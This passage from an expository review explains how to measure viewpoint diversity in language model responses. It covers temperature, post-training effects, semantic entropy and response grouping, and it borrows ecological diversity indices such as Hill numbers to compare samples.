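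Srivastava measured these quantities for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 passages from four books, at a temperature of 0.1, and found that W was 0.90 and D was 0.88. The collision entropy (−log₂ of the collision probability) of the averaged probabilities was 5.65 bits, whereas W alone would give 0.14 bits. The model was nearly certain of each next token, but its tokens varied widely from passage to passage.

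Variety in a response's vocabulary does not imply that the model could have given a different answer. A model that always returned the same essay would still use a wide range of words, but it would be certain of each token, and its response entropy would be 0.

### What temperature changes

In any one context, raising the temperature increases the entropy of the next token unless all tokens are already equally likely. Srivastava points out that raising it can increase or decrease the entropy of a whole text, because temperature changes both W and D.

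How much a higher temperature varies the viewpoints depends on how probable the alternatives already are. Suppose a response begins with "Ban" 99% of the time and "Keep" 1% of the time, and this word settles the stance. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds of 99 to 1 with their square root, about 10 to 1. "Keep" then begins 9% of responses, and the entropy of the stance rises from 0.08 to 0.44 bits. If the odds were a million to one, the same change would only bring them to a thousand to one. A sample of ten responses would almost certainly still show a single stance, although the higher temperature would vary the wording throughout.

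Raising the temperature varies some models' responses much more than others'. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the word associations of three models with those of people. At a temperature of 2, average variability scores were 33.8 for Mistral, 27.5 for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen, compared with 38.4 for people. Qwen's most likely answer was so much more probable than the alternatives that other words rarely came up. Higher temperatures also made the models' associations less typical of human ones.

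Sampling tokens more randomly does not reliably produce more varied meanings. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found no simple relationship between temperature and variety in meaning in repeated simulations of interacting language models. For some model families, separate runs were unexpectedly similar at a temperature of 2. One possible reason is that the conversations lost coherence, so the models used more varied words without developing different ideas.

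### Post-training and combined answers

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically by training it on example answers and then on human preferences or other rewards. Yang and colleagues found that post-training reduces the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. This result alone does not show whether the model also represents fewer viewpoints.

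Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor answers and combining several good ones. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, drawing five responses to each question. On one of their two datasets, 434 short questions about controversial topics, the average word overlap between responses to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, but the chat model's responses were also about eleven times as long.

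To see whether anything useful had disappeared, Lake and colleagues used their other dataset, 50 open-ended questions from online forums and similar sources. They had GPT-4 judge how fully a chat response covered the information in each of five base responses, and how helpful each base response was. Base responses with information that the chat response lacked were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained material that was also in the chat model's single, longer answer.

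Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the responses to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base responses took one side, while chat responses were labelled "both" much more often. The labels also varied less across the chat model's five responses. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

The entropy identity is consistent with this because it assumes one viewpoint per response. Three "yes" and two "no" answers have a stance entropy of 0.97 bits, while five "both" answers have an entropy of 0, even though each presents both sides. A fall in entropy is therefore evidence of lost viewpoints only if individual responses have not begun to cover more viewpoints.

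The evidence that they became broader is limited. "Both" covers two stances but may omit many of the reasons for them. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between viewpoint coverage scores and political neutrality, so a balanced tone does not guarantee coverage. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings may also have hidden some losses, since GPT-4 could have rated a blunt one-line defence of an unpopular position as unhelpful. Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they tested only small models and caution against extending this finding to high-stakes uses.

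More recent work supports part of their explanation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages, using 16 responses per prompt and measuring variety in meaning by the average distance between the responses' embeddings. Two fully post-trained versions, Think and Instruct, kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. The researchers repeated the comparison on tasks with checkable answers, using only correct responses. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained, so nearly all of it came from eliminating errors. For mathematics, 57–64% of the loss remained, and for following precise instructions, 83% remained.

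Responses to contested questions cannot be filtered for correctness. On PRISM, a dataset that the researchers used to test value pluralism, the Think version's responses had 78% less variety in meaning than the base model's. A classifier still found contradictions between the Think version's responses, but the researchers could not tell whether these were different stances or incoherence, or which perspectives had disappeared. Their measures compared responses with one another, so they did not test whether each response had become broader, the change that Lake and colleagues reported.

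Wording can also become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. In creative writing, the Think version's expectation-adjusted distinct score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Cheng and colleagues found that token entropy was more closely related to variety in meaning after post-training. They compared three pairs of base and tuned models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token raised the log-odds of embedding distance by 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. But at average entropy and a given length, the tuned models' responses were more alike in meaning than the base models' responses. None of the four tasks required taking a position on a contested question.

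A combined answer can include every viewpoint without showing how common each one is. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. This is a concern for anyone who uses a model to simulate a survey.

### Surprise at successive responses

Progressive conditional surprise, the measure that Khoriaty and colleagues tested on McDiv, also uses token probabilities but compares whole responses. A separate base model reads them one after another, and later ones become easier to predict if they repeat the same ideas or phrases. For the *k*-th response rₖ, the surprise is

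aₖ = −log₂ θ(rₖ | x, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / number of bytes in rₖ

Here θ is the probability that the base model assigns to the response given the prompt and the earlier responses. A byte is roughly one letter of English text. Khoriaty and colleagues average the values over many random orderings of the responses and use the surprise at the last response, aₙ.

Random characters would also remain surprising to the end, so the score is aₙ times a coherence term, 2^(−h), where *h* is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each response on its own. In an invented example, random text (h = 6, aₙ = 6) scores 0.09, ten near-copies of a fluent answer (h = 1, aₙ = 0.1) score 0.05, and ten fluent answers with little in common (h = 1, aₙ = 0.8) score 0.40.

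The score detects more than differences in vocabulary. On McDiv nuggets, where Tevet and Berant had removed the link between distinct-n and content, it correctly classified 79% of sets for sentence completion, 65% for replies and 63% for story endings. Distinct-n correctly classified 51% on each task, and Sentence-BERT correctly classified 85%, 76% and 80%, respectively.

Without the coherence term, the measure behaves more like a measure of varied wording. For sentence completion, aₙ had a correlation of 0.93 with temperature, slightly higher than distinct-n. On the smaller content test, its correlation with content diversity was 0.44, compared with 0.68 for Sentence-BERT. This may be because, by the entropy identity, aₙ includes the unpredictability of new wording even when the viewpoint is familiar. Conversely, an opposing viewpoint may add little to aₙ if it reuses most of the wording,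 as when "Cars should be banned downtown" follows "Cars should be allowed downtown" and only one word is surprising.

The coherence term raised the correlation with content diversity to 0.58, partly because the paraphrases in the test data were unusually dramatic. Khoriaty and colleagues also chose their formula after seeing how it performed on these datasets, so the results may be too favourable.

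They chose the formula before applying it to the training stages of OLMo-2-7B. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after training on example answers, 0.29 after training on preferences and 0.28 for the final model. Because surprise per byte tends to fall as a text goes on, they cut all responses to a prompt to the same length before scoring them. They dropped 111 of the original 300 prompts because the remaining text was too short.

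The score also depends on how many responses the base model is given. Khoriaty and colleagues tested artificial sets of ten responses and expected the highest score for a set containing three distinct, coherent kinds of answer. With both base models they tried, that set scored well below one that mixed coherent and incoherent text. By the tenth response, the base model had examples of all three kinds in its context and could predict the last response fairly well. They recommend plotting the surprise at every position in such cases, since the earlier values reflect variety that the final value does not capture.

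## Grouping responses by what they say

Before anyone can count viewpoints or calculate viewpoint entropy, they must decide which responses express the same viewpoint. Doing this by hand is slow because a set of 100 responses contains 4,950 pairs to compare. Researchers have automated this step, often to detect factual errors. Methods built for that purpose can split one stance into many groups or put opposite stances in the same group. Even with an accurate method, someone must choose how finely to divide the responses.

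### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy as a way to estimate when a language model's answer is likely to be wrong. If a model answers "Paris" in one run and "It's Paris" in the next, the difference is harmless. If it answers "Paris" and then "Rome", it is more likely to be guessing. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
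2. Test pairs of answers for entailment. One text entails another if a reader could infer the second from the first. A small language model trained for this task labels each pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", once in each direction. The software puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" is not a statement on its own.
3. Merge answers that entail each other. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
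4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over groups.

For a group *c* of answers *s* to a question *x*, the last step is

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers in c

Semantic entropy = −Σ P(c | x) × log₂ P(c | x)

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 1.36 bits. Merging the first two leaves groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. If the model had answered "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", there would be nothing to merge and semantic entropy would also be 1.36 bits.

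Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. For those services, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a discrete version that uses each group's share of the sample instead, and it performed about as well. If the groups matched the viewpoints exactly, the discrete version would give the viewpoint entropies calculated earlier for Samples A, B and C.

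Semantic entropy predicts well whether a model's answer is wrong, which was its original purpose. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks. When they compared a random question that a model had answered incorrectly with one it had answered correctly, semantic entropy was higher for the incorrect answer 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping. Kuhn and colleagues found that the number of groups alone also helped to predict errors. On a set of trivia questions, ten answers formed 1.9 groups on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

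These results show that the groups help predict errors, but they could do that even if many were too narrow. Kuhn and colleagues also checked the grouping itself by labelling 300 generated answers by hand. The entailment test matched their labels 92.7% of the time on the trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage. However, most of these answers were very short, and each question had a correct answer.

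### How one stance becomes many groups

Two-way entailment separates two answers whenever one contains a detail that the other lacks. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model, asked when a television service launched, answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

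Arguments contain many more such details. In Sample A, all ten responses support a car ban for the sake of clean air. Suppose four of them mention asthma, three mention soot on the cathedral and three mention smog. None of these statements entails another, so the method finds three groups and a semantic entropy of 1.57 bits, higher than the 1.36 bits for Sample B, even though Sample B has four viewpoints. If each response in Sample A had its own detail, the method would find ten groups and a semantic entropy of 3.32 bits, the same as the response entropy.

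A looser rule helps only in part. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would merge "Ban cars" with "Ban cars, for clean air", but the arguments about asthma and soot would remain apart. It can also make the number of groups depend on the order of the responses. If "Ban cars" comes first, "Ban cars, for clean air" and "Ban cars, for safety" both join it, giving one group. If the two longer responses come first, they form two groups because neither entails the other, and "Ban cars" then joins one of them.

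Merging responses that do not contradict each other would come closer to grouping by stance. But it would also merge "Cars are noisy" with either side of the debate, since a person can accept it and still oppose a ban.

### Other ways to form groups

The main alternatives differ in what they need, what they produce and how they tend to go wrong.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
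| Two-way entailment | Pairs of short answers | Groups with the same stated content | Splits a stance when details differ |
| Splitting into claims or opinions | A long response | A list of single statements | Separates a position from its conditions |
| Clustering embeddings | One embedding per text and a distance setting | Groups of nearby texts | Merges opposite positions on one subject |
| Trained equivalence classifier | Pairs that people have labelled, then new pairs | "Same" or "different" for each pair | Applies the labellers' idea of sameness to questions it does not suit |
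| Labels from a language model | A response and a set of instructions | A label for each response | Misses positions that the instructions leave out |
| Layered extraction | Many texts on one subject | Groups of sentences, then groups of texts | Groups texts by what they discuss |

Splitting long responses into claims is useful because two essays will almost never entail each other in full. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and break them into 150 factual claims. They then had a model write questions that each claim could answer, and compared new answers to those questions. Generating each sentence again and comparing the versions did not work, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Yao's extraction of opinions, described earlier, is a similar step for contested subjects.

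A list of statements still contains repeats, so grouping is still necessary. Splitting a response can also change its position. "Ban cars, with exemptions for residents" might become "ban cars" and "exempt residents from the ban". Counting the first statement as support for a full ban would then miss viewpoint 5.

Clustering embeddings avoids comparing every pair with a language model, but the embeddings of two answers on the same subject can be similar even when the answers disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* compared 1,000 correct answers with versions in which only the key fact had changed, such as Paris to Madrid. The average similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical, although the answers contradicted each other. Entailment models instead scored some matching answers too low, averaging only 0.29 for pairs of correct answers that differed greatly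 in length, such as "It is Paris" and a much longer sentence.

The same paper proposes training an embedding model to recognise when two answers state the same fact. It is trained to treat all correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct answer as different from an incorrect one. Using this model in existing methods improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. The training method cannot be applied directly to contested questions, because they have no list of correct answers from which to build the training pairs.

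Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on people's judgements for *NoveltyBench*. They count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses themselves and trained the classifier on 1,000 of those pairs. To count groups, their software compares each new response with a random member of every existing group.

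On average, ten responses from GPT-4o formed 2.9 groups, while ten from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B formed 6.7. Including a quality score reversed the order (3.27 for GPT-4o and 2.81 for Llama), so many of the small model's extra groups were probably of little use. When asked which car was best to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five printed responses, while eight people named eight different cars.

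Benefit to the user is a sensible standard for distinguishing recommendations or stories, but not viewpoints. Someone who has read that a car ban would reduce asthma may well benefit from also reading about the cathedral, so the two responses are different by this standard even though they express the same viewpoint.

A general-purpose language model can group responses by whatever standard its instructions describe. Lake and colleagues, for example, used the labels "yes", "no", "both" and "other", which group responses by stance. Other instructions could ask for the main reason. This flexibility is useful because the basis for the groups is explicit, but a fixed list of labels can hide new positions. "Ban cars on weekdays only" would end up under "both" or "other", along with unrelated responses.

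In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped Goodreads reviews of 100 books in two stages. For each book, they split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and clustered the sentences' embeddings to find "aspects", such as comments about the plot or the author's other work. They then described each review by how many of its sentences belonged to each aspect, and clustered the reviews into five "perspectives". This let them assign reviews by people and by language models to the same groups.

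With this approach, nobody has to list the perspectives in advance. But two reviewers who discuss the same aspects in the same proportions may have opposite opinions. The embeddings are meant to capture opinion as well as subject, but do so imperfectly. When Majer and colleagues examined errors by hand, they found a cluster in which one sentence had the opposite sentiment to the others. They also used sentence counts, so two reviews with the same balance of aspects could fall into different groups because one was longer.

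### Agreement with human groups

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several methods with groups made by a person. GPT-4-turbo generated questions with more than one correct answer, like "Name a continent". A person removed unsuitable and duplicate questions, leaving 131, and GPT-4o-mini answered each one 100 times. A human annotator then sorted the answers by meaning.

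The table shows the results for questions whose answers formed more than one group. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator both grouped together or both separated. Normalised mutual information measures how well one grouping predicts the other, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. The radius is the distance within which the clustering software treats two embeddings as neighbours.

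| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, judged by a small specialised model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, automatic density setting | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Embeddings did nearly as well as entailment when the radius was well chosen but much worse when it was not, and a researcher without human labels would have no easy way to tell the difference. The average similarity of 0.91 between contradictory answers helps explain why the radius matters so much. It corresponds to a distance of 0.09, which is outside a radius of 0.05 but inside a radius of 0.10. This comparison is rough because distances vary between embedding models.

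Pairwise agreement can make a method look better than it is. If 100 answers fall into ten equal groups, 91% of pairs belong in different groups, so a method that never merged anything would score 0.91. The study also relied on a single annotator, and people would probably agree less on how to group arguments than on how to group the names of continents.

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier on the 100 labelled pairs they had not used for training. Its accuracy was 79% according to the main text of their paper, but 71% according to an appendix. Majer and colleagues tested their clusters with GPT-4.1 instead of comparing them with human ones. They showed it four sentences from one cluster and an intruder from another, and it identified the intruder in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on how they chose the sentences. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. This suggests that the clusters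 of sentences are coherent, but it does not test the five perspectives.

Errors on individual pairs can greatly change the number of groups. Suppose a test wrongly separates 20% of pairs that belong together, and its errors are independent. The software would put all ten responses in Sample A into one group only if the test were right nine times in a row, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%. On average it would find two groups, although the sample contains only one viewpoint. Wrong merges lower the count and can make a varied sample look uniform. The two kinds of error may cancel out in an average, but the individual counts would still be unreliable.

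### Topics and positions

A method can also group responses accurately by something other than viewpoint. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which climate change solutions language models mention. They collected 50 responses from each of 29 models to each of 64 similar prompts, such as a request to describe the best concrete solution in one sentence. GPT-5-mini extracted keywords from the responses. The researchers then sorted a sample of the keywords into 48 topics, partly by hand, and software assigned the rest by their similarity to the sorted keywords. In a manual check, about 89% of the software's assignments were correct.

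Post-training changed which topics the models mentioned. Compared with small base models, large post-trained models had about 45 times the odds of mentioning renewable energy and were less likely to mention alternative economic systems or social and political change. Peter and colleagues found a similar pattern for poverty and homelessness, where post-trained models mentioned universal basic income more often and reform of landlordship less often. An overall diversity score would have shown that the responses had become more alike, but not which topics had become less common.

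However, responses that mention the same topic can take different positions on it. "Nuclear power is the best solution" and "Nuclear power takes too long to build" both count as mentions of nuclear energy. The prompts asked for the best solution, so most mentions were probably endorsements, and the topics may be a fair guide to positions here. If the prompts had asked whether a country should build nuclear plants, nearly every response would mention nuclear energy, whichever side it took.

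The same problem arises with the car ban. "A ban would ruin the shops" and "A ban would bring shoppers back" share a topic but take opposite sides. The responses about asthma and the cathedral have different topics, health and heritage, but express the same viewpoint. A model can therefore cover many topics while always taking the same side, or argue both sides on a single topic.

Peter and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They contrast their study with research on the stances models express, and with work by Wright and colleagues that compares the range of claims in model responses and web search results.

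### How finely to divide

The number of viewpoints depends on what the annotator chooses to count as a difference, so even perfect agreement with an annotator would not settle it. Sample B, for example, has four groups when divided by reason but two when divided by stance.

| Sample | Groups by reason | Entropy by reason | Groups by stance | Entropy by stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
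| B | 4 | 1.36 bits | 2 | 0.72 bits |
| C | 2 | 1.00 bits | 2 | 1.00 bits |

Sample B is more diverse than Sample C when responses are grouped by reason. Grouping by stance gives both samples the same number of groups, but C has the higher entropy because its responses are evenly divided, while B's are split eight to two. The chain rule from the previous section separates Sample B's 1.357 bits of entropy by reason into 0.722 bits of variation between stances and 0.635 bits of variation in the reasons given for the same stance. All of Sample C's variation is between stances.

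Biologists have a similar dispute about species. Under a definition associated with the zoologist Ernst Mayr, a species is a group of populations that interbreed in nature and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. This doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually, and it is hard to apply to populations that never meet. Some biologists instead define a species as the smallest group with a common ancestry and a distinguishing trait. This tends to produce more species, because populations with distinct traits may still be able to interbreed.

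The number of viewpoints counted in a model's responses can double because a researcher has started to separate them by the reasons they give. A count of species can also rise without anyone discovering a new animal. Zoologists long treated African elephants as one species, but many now recognise two, the savanna elephant and the forest elephant. Biologists can use breeding and ancestry as evidence for such a division, but responses to a question about cars have no obvious equivalent.

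Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context. People disagree about which similarities matter, so the paper's framework requires its users to specify the relevant differences, and how to score them, before measuring anything. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the prompt and opening did not specify the nurse's gender, the typical story had a female nurse in a heterosexual relationship. A researcher who grouped the same stories by setting or plot could have found plenty of variety and missed this pattern.

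On this view, the claim that a model represents four viewpoints is incomplete without the rule used to separate them. The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone predicting a referendum may need to group responses only by stance, while a city council that wants to hear objections before it acts also needs to group them by the reasons they give. Another option is to group people by how they vote on a set of statements. This bases the divisions between viewpoints on a population's votes, although someone still has to choose the statements.

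One reply is that researchers usually want to compare models, and a comparison may hold under several groupings even if the counts change. For example, sample A is the least diverse of the three by either reason or stance. But researchers have to check each comparison, because although merging groups never increases a sample's number of groups or its entropy, it can reduce them by different amounts in different samples, as it does in B and C.

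Majer and colleagues used the book reviews to test real models. They gave each model a series of personas, such as a description of a particular kind of reader, and measured what share of the aspects and perspectives in the human reviews its own reviews covered.

| Model, with personas | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
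| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The order of the models is exactly reversed. This may be because Gemini mentioned nearly every aspect but combined them in much the same way in each review. The two columns differ in how finely they group text and also in what they group, since one groups sentences and the other groups whole reviews. Coverage of perspectives also varied widely from book to book.

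Other comparisons gave the same result for aspects and perspectives. Human reviews were more diverse than any model's. Their entropy over aspects was 5.0 bits, compared with at most 4.5 for the models, and they covered 97.6% of the perspectives. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers built the groups from human reviews, so an aspect that only a model raised could not count. Compared with a plain request for a review, personas increased coverage of both aspects and perspectives for four of the five models. For the fifth, OLMo 2 1B, they increased coverage of aspects from 72.7% to 75.6% but reduced coverage of perspectives from 43.4% to 39.5%.

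## Counting viewpoints and weighing how common they are

Sorting responses into viewpoints produces a list of shares: 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% for Sample B, and 50% and 50% for Sample C. Ecologists argued for decades about how much rare species should count compared with common ones. Most now use Hill numbers, whose values depend on that weighting, so researchers have to state the weight they chose.

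### The dispute over species diversity

By 1970, ecologists had proposed so many diversity indices that Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, thought "species diversity" had come to mean only "something to do with community structure". Most indices combined richness, the number of species, with evenness, how equally individuals are spread over them. But nobody had defined diversity precisely enough to settle how to weight the two, and Hurlbert doubted that anyone would find an objective way to decide.

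As a result, two standard indices can rank the same communities in opposite orders. Samples B and C are an example. B has the higher viewpoint entropy, 1.36 bits against 1.00. The Gini–Simpson index instead measures the chance that two random draws belong to different kinds:

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of kind *i*, and the two draws are made with replacement. The index is 0.48 for B and 0.50 for C, so C now ranks slightly above B.

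Hurlbert recommended abandoning the word "diversity" and measuring properties with a plain biological meaning. The chance that two encounters involve different species is one of these, since it matters to an insect searching a rainforest for its host plant. Another is the number of species that an animal can expect to meet in *n* random encounters:

Expected number of species = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

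For language models, this is the number of viewpoints that someone who reads *n* responses can expect to find. If the shares in the samples are the model's true probabilities, the results are:

| Responses read | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 2.00 |

Someone who reads two responses will find slightly more viewpoints in C, but someone who reads three or more will find more in B. Hurlbert warned that such reversals can happen in any comparison of species counts, and noted that the statistician Udny Yule had met the same problem in the 1940s when comparing different authors' vocabularies.

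Some ecologists complained that the indices neglected rare species that might be vital to an ecosystem. Hurlbert replied that abundance and importance are different properties. The fungus that causes chestnut blight accounts for very little of the growth in eastern United States forests but has a major influence on them. Similarly, one unusual objection in a hundred responses might change a city council's mind about a car ban. A measure based only on frequencies cannot detect this importance, whatever weight it gives to rare viewpoints.

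### Hill numbers

As Tuomisto recounts in an encyclopedia article, Hill argued in 1973 for a logically coherent definition of diversity. Hill's paper, *Diversity and Evenness*, brought several rival indices into one family, which gives its results as an effective number of species. An effective number of 2.5 means that the community is as diverse as one with between two and three equally common species. The formula for order *q* is

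D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The sum covers only the kinds that are present. One can also calculate the Hill number from an average. Each response in Sample B gets a value equal to the share of the sample that expresses the same viewpoint, so seven responses get 0.7 and three get 0.1. The average measures how common a typical response's viewpoint is, and dividing 1 by it gives the effective number.

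The order *q* determines the type of average. Order 2 uses the arithmetic mean, 0.52, which gives an effective number of 1.92. Order 1 uses the geometric mean, 0.39, which gives 2.56. Order 0 uses the harmonic mean, 0.25, which gives 4. Small values pull the harmonic mean down strongly, so rare viewpoints count for more at low orders.

| Order q | Formula | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
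| 0 | Number of viewpoints | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 1 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1 | 1.92 | 2 |
| Infinity | 1 / largest share | 1 | 1.43 | 2 |

At order 0, every share raised to the power 0 is 1, so the sum counts the viewpoints. The general formula is undefined at order 1 because its exponent divides by zero, but as *q* approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy. With entropy in bits, this is 2 to the power of the entropy, which for Sample B is 2^1.357 = 2.56. Order 2 depends on the same sum of squares as the Gini–Simpson index, and infinite order depends only on the share of the most common viewpoint.

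Sample B is therefore more diverse than C at orders 0 and 1 but less diverse at order 2. Sample A has an effective number of 1 at every order.

Hill numbers also satisfy the replication principle, meaning that pooling two equally large communities with the same pattern of shares but no species in common doubles the diversity. Suppose another model gives ten responses split 7, 1, 1, 1 over four viewpoints not found in Sample B. Pooling these responses with Sample B gives eight viewpoints, two with shares of 35% and six with 5%.

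| Measure | Sample B | Pooled set |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number, order 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Hill number, order 1 | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| Hill number, order 2 | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| Viewpoint entropy | 1.36 bits | 2.36 bits |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.48 | 0.74 |

According to *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), Hill numbers are the only diversity measures that satisfy this principle together with five other conditions that Leinster set out in 2021. The 2026 paper is about genetics, where researchers want to know how many genetic variants effectively contribute to a trait. It shows that four measures recently proposed for this purpose correspond to Hill numbers of orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity.

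The effective number of viewpoints also doubles at every order if an annotator splits each viewpoint into two equally common versions, even though no response has changed. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) gives the analogous example of treating the males and females of every species as separate species. Hill numbers therefore don't help decide how finely to divide viewpoints.

### Why entropy is not a number of viewpoints

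Jost accepted Shannon entropy as an index of diversity, but only in the sense that a sphere's radius is an index of its volume. An engineer who used one in place of the other would get dangerously wrong results. A community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but its entropy is 4 bits compared with 3. Similarly, if a model's viewpoint entropy fell from 4 bits to 3, its effective number of viewpoints would fall by half, from 16 to eight, so it would be misleading to report that the model had lost a quarter of its diversity.

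The Gini–Simpson index is even less sensitive to changes in the number of kinds when there are many. Hurlbert calculated that communities of 2, 10 and 100 equally common species score 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. If a model went from 100 equally common viewpoints to 10, it would lose 90% of them, but the index would fall by only 9%.

Hurlbert concluded from these figures that once a community has a moderate number of species, adding more makes little difference to an individual living in it. Jost would object to calling the index a diversity. The two positions are compatible, because the chance that two responses express different viewpoints does fall only from 99% to 90%. That chance is misleading only when someone treats it as a count of viewpoints. Hurlbert also gave the formula for converting it into an equivalent number of species, which is the Hill number of order 2.

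Larger errors arise in comparisons between communities. A common measure of similarity between two communities is their average diversity divided by the diversity of the two combined. Jost imagined a bird community in Costa Rica and another in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared. The ratio is 0.5 with the number of species, 0.85 with Shannon entropy and 0.99 with the Gini–Simpson index. With the Gini–Simpson index, two models that never expressed the same viewpoint could therefore look almost identical. Converting the values to effective numbers before dividing gives 0.5 in all three cases, the lowest possible value for two communities of equal weight.

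Jost found the same problem in published data on 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in one layer as in the other. The ratio of Gini–Simpson indices was still 0.95, which would suggest two very similar communities. The ratio of effective numbers was 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.5.

Each of these indices can be converted to an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would produce the same value. With D equally common species, the Gini–Simpson index is 1 − 1/D, so Sample B's 0.48 gives D = 1/0.52 = 1.92. Jost showed that all indices based on the same sum, Σ pᵢ^q, give the same effective number, so many of the indices that Hurlbert complained about differ only in scale. Choosing the order q still requires a judgement about how to weigh rare and common species,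 and Hurlbert saw no objective basis for that judgement.

Order 1 has another advantage when viewpoints form a hierarchy. Entropies add under the chain rule, so their effective numbers multiply. Sample B's 2.56 effective viewpoints equal 1.65 effective stances times 1.55 effective reasons per stance. Jost uses the same relationship to separate diversity within communities from differences between them, and advises against using the Gini–Simpson index for this when communities have unequal weights.

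Estève and colleagues write that ecologists increasingly agree on using Hill numbers. They compare language technology today to ecology when ecologists kept introducing new indices.

### When diversity profiles cross

A diversity profile is a graph of the Hill number against the order *q*. It is flat if all kinds are equally common and slopes downwards otherwise, more steeply for a more uneven community. Sample C's profile is flat at 2, while Sample B's falls from 4 at order 0 towards 1.43.

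If one profile is above another at every order, the ranking does not depend on how much weight rare kinds receive. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies Hill numbers to AI-generated images, illustrates this with two forests. One has ten species and an effective number of 10 at every order, while the other has two species and an effective number that starts at 2 and falls as the order increases. The first forest is therefore more diverse by Hill numbers, whichever order is used.

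The profiles of Samples B and C cross at an order of about 1.8. B is more diverse below that order and C above it, so which sample is more diverse depends on the order chosen. Two researchers analyzing the same responses would reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake, if one reported only order 1 and the other only order 2.

Crossings also occur in comparisons of people and models. Srivastava cites France and Albinsson (2026), in which measures based on entropy and on concentration could rank human and model text differently. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Evaluating the diversity of AI-generated content with diversity profiles*. According to Srivastava, they recommend reporting profiles across both orders and scales.

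### Measuring evenness separately

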